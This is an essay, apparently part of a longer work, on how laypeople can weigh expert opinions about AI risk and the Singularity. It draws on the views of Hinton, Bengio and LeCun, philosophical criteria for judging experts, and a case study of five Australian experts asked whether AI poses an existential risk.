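*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a post written after Hinton began to speak out, considers how much weight the three pioneers' views deserve. Its author had a friend who was unconvinced by arguments about AI risk until he heard Hinton. In the pioneers' favour, they have worked on neural networks for 30 to 40 years, and they were right to persist through a long period when most AI researchers thought the approach was a dead end.

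The post also cautions that the three may have been partly lucky. They were drawn to neural networks by their resemblance to the brain, which is probably not why the networks work so well. A reader replied that the three had imitated the brain because it was so capable, and had ended up with capable machines. The post adds that the pioneers no longer build the most advanced systems and, like almost everyone else, failed to predict how fast AI would improve in the early 2020s. It concludes that their opinions deserve more weight than most other people's, but that no individual expert deserves as much on this subject as a physicist would have deserved on the atomic bomb, so the friend had changed his mind too much.

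Hinton did have a reason that came from his own research. He had been looking for a way to train networks that was more like how brains learn. He concluded that the standard method, backpropagation, which adjusts a network by working backwards from its errors, was better than anything the brain could be doing. Few people are better qualified to make that comparison. His conclusion supports the view that machines could learn more efficiently than people, but it doesn't show whether they would then take control.

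Hinton and Bengio's two-to-one majority over LeCun should not be treated as a winning vote. LeCun did postdoctoral work with Hinton, and Bengio worked with LeCun at Bell Labs, so their opinions are not fully independent. Suppose that Hinton's warning triples a layperson's odds, Bengio's multiplies them by only 1.5 because he and Hinton have much in common, and LeCun's dissent halves them. A layperson who started at 10 per cent would end at 20 per cent, which is lower than the 25 per cent of someone who had heard only Hinton.

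These three names have an advantage over any open letter because the Turing Award committee chose them for their research, not for their opinions on AI risk. The one who disagrees is therefore as visible as the two who agree. Journalists can still obscure his disagreement, as in HotNews.ro's headline *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, which describes the "godfathers of AI" as worried about a dangerous explosion. Readers have to continue past the headline to learn that two of them worked on the September paper and LeCun did not.

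LeCun also disagrees with the other two less than it seems. All three signed a 2015 letter calling for research to make AI reliable and beneficial, and both Bengio and LeCun signed the economists' statement in 2026. So LeCun agrees that AI deserves safety research and could transform the economy, but he disagrees about whether today's methods will lead to human-level intelligence and whether people would lose control of machines that had it. Since three people with such similar training have reached opposite conclusions about control, expert knowledge of deep learning evidently doesn't settle that question. LeCun has interests too, since he left Meta to start a company based on a different approach to AI.

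Campaigners also simplify what Hinton and Bengio believe. The Future of Life Institute writes that the two expect superintelligence "in as little as five years". In 2023 Hinton gave a range of 5 to 20 years and said he had little confidence in it.

In 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible. The prize made him much more famous, but it rewarded work that had been public for decades and had already earned him a Turing Award, so people who knew that work had no new reason to trust his forecasts. People who had never heard of him learned that he had made fundamental contributions to AI, but they could easily misunderstand the label "Nobel laureate in physics". Some might dismiss him as another physicist speaking outside his field, and others might imagine that physics had given him a special insight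 into the Singularity. Frank Wilczek, who wrote the 2014 article with Hawking, is also a Nobel laureate in physics, but he won for explaining the force that binds quarks together.

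## How a layperson can decide whom to rely on

A layperson deciding whether to believe Hinton or LeCun needs evidence beyond the prize they share. Goldman lists five kinds that a novice can use: the arguments the experts exchange, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He was writing about experts in general, and some of these kinds of evidence are much less useful for claims about the Singularity than for medicine or engineering.

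### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A novice can learn something from a debate without knowing which statements in it are true. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly has no answer, Goldman thinks the novice can reasonably infer that the first knows the subject better. He calls this indirect justification, because the novice judges the experts before judging the claim. He is warier of quick, smooth answers, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give those too. In the Singularity debate, a novice can spot newcomers this way, since a laureate who has never met the standard objections to Good's argument will soon run out of replies. But Hanson and Yudkowsky have had years to prepare answers to each other, so a novice who watches them may learn only that both know the subject.

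Agreement among experts is strong evidence when they reached it at least partly independently, but they don't agree on the date or dangers of the Singularity. From 1923 to 1993, the governing American test for scientific testimony in court was whether the principle behind it was generally accepted in its field. No date for the Singularity could have met that standard, because no field has accepted a method for calculating one. Agreement is more useful on narrow questions, such as whether a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis is valid.

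Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. Examiners award doctorates to people who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners accept. A doctorate in machine learning is therefore good evidence that someone understands how AI systems work. No university tests people on predicting an intelligence explosion, so a layperson can learn from credentials which part of the claim someone has studied, but not who is right about all of it.

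An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a layperson to find out. Goldman says that a novice with no other evidence should prefer an expert who shows no sign of bias to a rival who has a clear reason to mislead. Such a clear contrast is rare in this debate, because company employees, campaigners and academics all have something to gain. A layperson can therefore seldom choose a side by comparing interests, but can use them to decide which statements to check.

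Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can use. Even a novice who can't judge an expert's present answers can check some of the earlier ones, because a claim that only experts can assess when it is made may later become easy for anyone to check. Goldman's example is a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, which most people can't assess today but anyone in Santa Fe can check on the day by looking up. A novice who sees an expert get many such predictions right can infer that the expert has some special knowledge, without knowing what it is.

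The predictions also have to be hard to guess. A doctor who repeatedly picks the right drug out of thousands is probably not just lucky. But if 1,000 people toss coins to answer five yes-or-no questions about the future of AI, about 31 of them will get all five right, and journalists are likely to interview those 31. AI experts have a record of predicting benchmark scores a year or two ahead, which they have tended to underestimate, but nobody has a record of predicting intelligence explosions.

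### Anderson's criteria

Anderson (2011) is more optimistic. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, she argues that anyone with a high school education and web access can judge whether a scientist is trustworthy by assessing the scientist's expertise, honesty and responsiveness to criticism. The layperson then checks whether the trustworthy scientists agree.

Anderson ranks expertise on eight levels. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree in a distant subject and then scientists with a doctorate in another field. The fourth level is for outside scientists with a relevant skill, such as a statistician checking the statistics. Above them are people trained in the field, those who regularly publish in it, those whose findings others build on, and finally the field's leaders. She thinks the weight a layperson gives to testimony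 should rise especially steeply over the top three levels.

The same person can be on different levels for different parts of a claim about the Singularity. On how neural networks learn, Hinton is on the eighth level and Stephen Hawking would have been on the third. On what AI will do to wages, Hinton is on the third level and the economist Daron Acemoglu is on the eighth. Anderson counts a Nobel Prize as a sign of leadership only in the field that awarded it, so a physicist's prize doesn't raise their level on either question.

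Signs of dishonesty include faking data, using misleading statistics, persistently misrepresenting opponents, and accepting payment from people with a stake in the answer, whether or not it is disclosed. Signs of unresponsiveness include avoiding peer review and taking a claim to the press before making the case to other experts.

Another sign is repeating a claim after someone has answered it. In Anderson's example, a person who denies evolution says that no fossils show animals in transition from one species to another. A palaeontologist replies by listing a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. If the denier just repeats the claim, a layperson who knows nothing about fossils can see that this is no answer. If the denier says instead that two of the animals were reptiles, the reply is false but does address the evidence, and the layperson needs some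 biology to reject it.

This test works well on claims about the Singularity. An enthusiast may predict superhuman AI by a certain year, watch the year pass, and announce a new one without explaining the error. A sceptic may say that machines will never do a certain task and keep saying so after one has done it. A layperson can notice either failure without understanding how the machines work.

Anderson tested her criteria on climate change, using only pages from a simple web search. There she found a survey of peer-reviewed papers: 75 per cent accepted or assumed that people were warming the climate, 25 per cent took no position on recent change, and none disagreed. Someone who ran a similar search on the Singularity would find no settled discipline in which to rank people and no consensus to adopt. In such cases, she advises suspending judgement until the experts converge. A minister can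 do that and still prepare for an intelligence explosion, because preparing for one doesn't require expecting it.

Her rule about peer review also fits this subject poorly. A layperson who ignored everything on company websites would miss some of the best evidence about what AI systems can do, because AI companies know things about their own systems that outsiders don't.

### Cognitive islands

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a subject a "cognitive island" if only an expert in it can recognise another expert. On an island, people without expertise can't test who is an expert, either directly or through a link to another subject where they can. Bridge-building isn't an island, because anyone can see whether the bridge stays up. The theory of materials is harder to test directly, but it isn't an island either, because it is linked to bridge-building. Nguyen's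 candidates for islands are morality and art.

People on an island can fall into what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. Someone with poor taste in painting may choose a poor critic as a guide. The critic's lessons make that person's taste worse, so the next critic they choose is likely to be worse still. Each choice seems sound because each new guide confirms what the earlier ones taught.

Laypeople can check only part of the expertise behind a claim about the Singularity. Anyone can test whether an AI system writes a working program, so people who build such systems can demonstrate their skill to outsiders. But no test yet exists of whether they can foresee what happens once AI designs its own successors. Without one, a reader who starts with a vague fear of AI may pick a writer who shares it, learn from that writer which objections to dismiss, and then judge every later author by how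 well they dismiss them. A reader who starts out convinced that AI is hype can do the same with writers who explain away every new result.

Nguyen concludes only that relying on an island's experts is riskier, not that they are useless. The obvious precaution is to rely on them mainly where their claims can be tested. If a group's members also make predictions about the coming year, outsiders can check whether its way of thinking works on anything. A layperson can also ask what the group's best-informed critics think of it, since the members' praise for one another doesn't help.

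### Levy's objection and a reply

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Neil Levy argues that philosophers should stop looking for criteria of this kind. He agrees that Goldman's and Anderson's criteria pick out real signs of reliability, but objects that applying them to a lasting dispute takes the expertise that the novice lacks.

To judge whether experts agree for good reasons, a novice has to know how much those experts should rely on one another. Biologists rightly accept the theory of evolution partly on trust, and an outsider could mistake that for groupthink. Track records can be just as hard to judge. New brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can fit them, but not that the car needed them. Even a recession's effect on deaths is hard to establish. Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides and more than 250,000 extra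 deaths from cancer, yet others have found that total deaths tend to fall in a recession. Levy concludes that novices who try to settle such questions are trespassing, much like the experts Ballantyne describes who leave their own fields.

Levy thinks people use the criteria for judging experts only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will check a professor's credentials and trust the professor, and someone who trusts an institute that denies climate change will do the same with a scientist who won its prize. Levy would rather improve the environment in which people get information than the way they check experts. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller's reputation, societies developed trade associations and stock exchanges, and he thinks we need something similar for information.

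Thomas Grundmann's *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* provides material for the best reply to Levy, although it wasn't written as one. Grundmann too doubts that laypeople can learn much from a debate, since a quack may perform as well as an expert. But he thinks they can treat working scientists as minimally competent, because science at its best selects trained people, rewards rigour and makes them compete. They can then follow the view that a large majority of those scientists share. They should withdraw this trust if they learn that the system has stopped working, as it did in the Soviet Union when the state backed Trofim Lysenko's false theories of heredity.

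Levy could correctly say that this only extends trust from science to scientists, but people have reasons for trusting science that don't depend on anyone's word. Eclipses happen when astronomers say they will, and aircraft stay in the air. A layperson who follows climate scientists is therefore in a better position than one who follows the institute, even if both feel equally sure.

Grundmann's second step fails for the Singularity because no large majority exists. Levy is therefore right that a layperson can't use the criteria to choose between Hinton and LeCun. A layperson can still use the criteria to prefer either man to a film director, a choice that takes much less expertise. Levy mentions that choosing between rival answers may take less knowledge than working one out, because a person can start with what the rivals agree on. Hinton and LeCun agree that AI deserves safety research,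 so a layperson can accept this without deciding which of them is right about the rest.

### How people respond to a scientist's name

Most people don't apply a list of criteria when they read a scientist's claim. In an experiment published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2022, Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues showed 10,195 participants in 24 countries obscure, meaningless statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. In every country, participants found the statements more credible when they were attributed to the scientist. This difference, which the researchers called the "Einstein effect", was smaller among more religious participants but didn't disappear.

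Trusting scientists more than gurus is often sensible. But the statements meant nothing, which should worry a reader because the scientist's standing made up for a complete lack of content. A physicist who says something vague but profound-sounding about machine minds will probably benefit in the same way.

In 1996 Joel Cooper and colleagues showed mock jurors a trial in which scientists disagreed about whether a chemical had made a man ill. Jurors found the expert with better credentials more persuasive when the testimony was complicated, but credentials made little difference when it was easy to follow. Most people find arguments about an intelligence explosion complicated, so famous names probably influence them a lot.

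Neither experiment tested whether audiences discount an expert who is speaking outside their own field. People do understand that experts know different things. Donna Lutz and Frank Keil asked children aged three to five whether a doctor or a car mechanic would know more about various subjects, and the four- and five-year-olds often chose sensibly even when the question wasn't about an ordinary part of either job. But the children were given two experts to compare, while a newspaper reader usually sees only one, with nobody from the relevant field for comparison. It may help to ask what other kind of expert might know more about the subject.

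### Trusting someone who trusts someone else

Few people hear from experts directly. They rely on a journalist, a blogger or a well-read friend, so they have to judge that person as well. Goldman's account allows for this, because a novice who has confirmed that a few people are experts can also trust others whom those experts have trained or recommend.

A nurse might read a science writer's articles on hospital infections for several years and find that they are accurate and that the writer admits when the evidence is thin. She then has some reason to believe the writer about AI, which she can't check. Her evidence is about the writer's habits, such as asking the right specialists and reporting their views faithfully, so it applies to the articles on AI as long as the writer uses the same habits there.

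A nurse may trust a writer whose reporting on infections has proved accurate. That record is no reason to trust the writer's personal predictions, which the nurse has never tested. It may also be a poor guide to the writer's reporting on the Singularity, which is a harder subject to report. Most specialists would give similar answers about how an infection spreads, so it hardly matters which one the writer calls, but the choice of specialist largely decides what an article on the Singularity will say.

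Small risks add up over several steps, even when no single step looks unsafe. In an invented example, a writer has an 80 per cent chance of choosing a well-informed source, that source has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and the published article has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the meaning. The chance that everything goes well is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 58 per cent.

The Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025), in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, admits that reporters often can't assess what experts tell them. He cites a study of news in nine countries in which experts made up 26 per cent of the sources in online media, 19 per cent in print and 10 per cent on television. Reporters often quote someone instead of checking the claim, because quoting moves the burden of proof to the speaker. Time also describes how quoting an expert gives authority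 to both the expert and the media. A physicist can become known as an authority on AI in this way without anyone checking what the physicist knows about it.

Nguyen (2018), in *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy*, discusses the philosopher Elijah Millgram's view that many practical arguments now span so many specialised fields that nobody can assess the whole of one. An intermediary who vouches for an entire Singularity-type claim can't have checked it all either. A good intermediary makes clear which specialist supplied each part, so that readers can tell the reporting from the writer's own opinion.

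The physicist on LessWrong also relied on trust at second hand, thinking well of Yudkowsky because Robin Hanson did. Hanson's good opinion could justify respecting Yudkowsky, but not believing his forecasts.

### Checking one person's record

A layperson can sometimes check an influential person's track record, as the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel did in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments but asked how much weight people should give the estimate itself.

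He started with predictions of Yudkowsky's that had clearly failed. In 1999, Yudkowsky, then about 20, guessed that advanced nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to destroy humanity by default. In 2001, Yudkowsky thought his own small team would create an AI that surpassed people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Garfinkel put less certain cases in a separate group. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement who would discover some deep insights and, with little computing power, write an AI able to reprogram itself. Progress since then has required enormous amounts of computing power and data, which Garfinkel thinks fits Hanson's side better. He adds that Hanson also made a mistake in praising Cyc, a project to build AI by entering facts and rules by hand, which now looks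 like a dead end.

Garfinkel's check of Yudkowsky's record is a good model for checking anyone. He used predictions that Yudkowsky had written down before anyone knew the outcome. He chose some that resembled Yudkowsky's present confident forecast of doom from AI, because a confident forecast of doom from nanotechnology is better evidence about it than a forecast about an election would be. He also looked for signs that Yudkowsky had learned from his mistakes, and said he knew of no public acknowledgement of them.

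Garfinkel also acknowledged the weaknesses of his method. He said that he had deliberately picked bad predictions, that Yudkowsky hadn't had time to review the post, and that there was about a 50 per cent chance he would later want to correct something in it. The selection matters most, because a critic could find ten embarrassing examples even from someone who got 90 out of 100 predictions right. The post therefore shows that Yudkowsky has been confidently wrong about this kind of question, but not how often he is wrong. Garfinkel reasonably concludes only that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is intelligent and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

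One critic replied that judging people by their track records is unfair to original thinkers, who will always have mixed records, and that cautious researchers look better mainly because they never said anything bold. The critic preferred to correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still give his general outlook a lot of weight. Garfinkel answered that someone can be unusually innovative without giving unusually accurate probabilities.

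This distinction is useful because people defer to experts for different purposes. Someone deciding what to read should value originality, while someone deciding how to spend money may need an accurate figure. Another commenter gave the example of work to stop a pandemic from ending humanity. If AI is 99.99 per cent certain to kill everyone, that work matters in only one case in 10,000, but if the figure is 50 per cent, it matters in half of all cases.

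### Five experts and one question

In October 2025, the website The Conversation asked five experts at Australian institutions whether AI poses an existential risk. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), each answered yes or no and gave reasons in a few paragraphs. Three said no. Two days later, Startup Daily reported this as "60% said no" in the headline of *We asked 5 experts if AI is an existential risk* (2025).

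The percentage makes five people's answers look like survey results. Even if 70 per cent of all AI experts would answer yes, an editor who picked five at random would get mostly noes about one time in six. The five people behind the percentage also answered different questions.

| Expert and field | Answer | Question the expert mainly answered | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaron Snoswell, AI accountability | No | Is AI about to become too intelligent? | Current systems match patterns and are unreliable, and the risks come from human choices |
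| Niusha Shafiabady, computational intelligence | Yes | Could more capable AI lead to large-scale misuse and a loss of control? | Leading models are becoming more general, and many experts and governments have issued warnings |
| Sarah Vivienne Bentley, responsible innovation | No | Does the threat come from machines or from people? | People write, pay for and regulate AI |
| Seyedali Mirjalili, artificial intelligence | Yes | Could people destroy civilisation with AI? | Military use could reduce human control and start an arms race |
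| Simon Coghlan, digital ethics | No | Is a dangerous superintelligence coming soon? | Language models lack reliable logical and factual understanding |

Mirjalili said he was more concerned about people using AI to destroy civilisation than about AI taking over by itself. Snoswell and Bentley also thought that any danger would come from people, but unlike Mirjalili, they didn't call it an existential risk from AI. Snoswell and Shafiabady do disagree on a factual question, namely how significant the recent progress of AI systems is. None of the five discussed whether AI would improve itself or gave a probability of their own.

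Goldman's and Anderson's criteria help a little. Whether current systems can reason is a question for machine learning, so Coghlan, an ethicist, was partly relying on others when he wrote that many experts consider the systems' intelligence seriously limited. Bentley needed no technical knowledge to point out that people are responsible for AI, but people were also responsible for nuclear weapons, and that didn't make the weapons safe. Shafiabady cited the 2023 extinction statement and surveys with a median estimate of about 5 per cent. A reader who already knows about these shouldn't treat her mention of them as additional evidence.

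Snoswell disclosed that he had belonged to a team with an OpenAI research grant, and that the grant had ended by then. It funded work on ways to measure the moral competence of AI systems. It isn't clear which answer the grant would have encouraged, so it gives little reason to discount his. The article doesn't include the experts' track records, and because they wrote separately, readers can't see how they would respond to each other.

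Snoswell and Coghlan's doubts about AI's abilities, which are part of the case for "no", deserve less weight now than they did in 2025. Snoswell wrote that mounting evidence showed that the foundation of current systems was incompatible with reasoned thought. That is hard to reconcile with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude 13 months later, even though outsiders don't know how much of the work Claude did. Both had allowed that future advances might change their assessment.

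A reader who began with a 5 per cent estimate of the risk should stay close to it after reading the article, because the five experts weren't all answering the same question. Treating their answers as votes, by halving the odds for each no and doubling them for each yes, would lower the estimate to about 2.6 per cent. The article gives more reason to change the makeup of the estimate than its size. A larger share should go to people misusing AI, since Mirjalili and Shafiabady both explained how that could happen, and none of the three who said no argued that people would use AI well.
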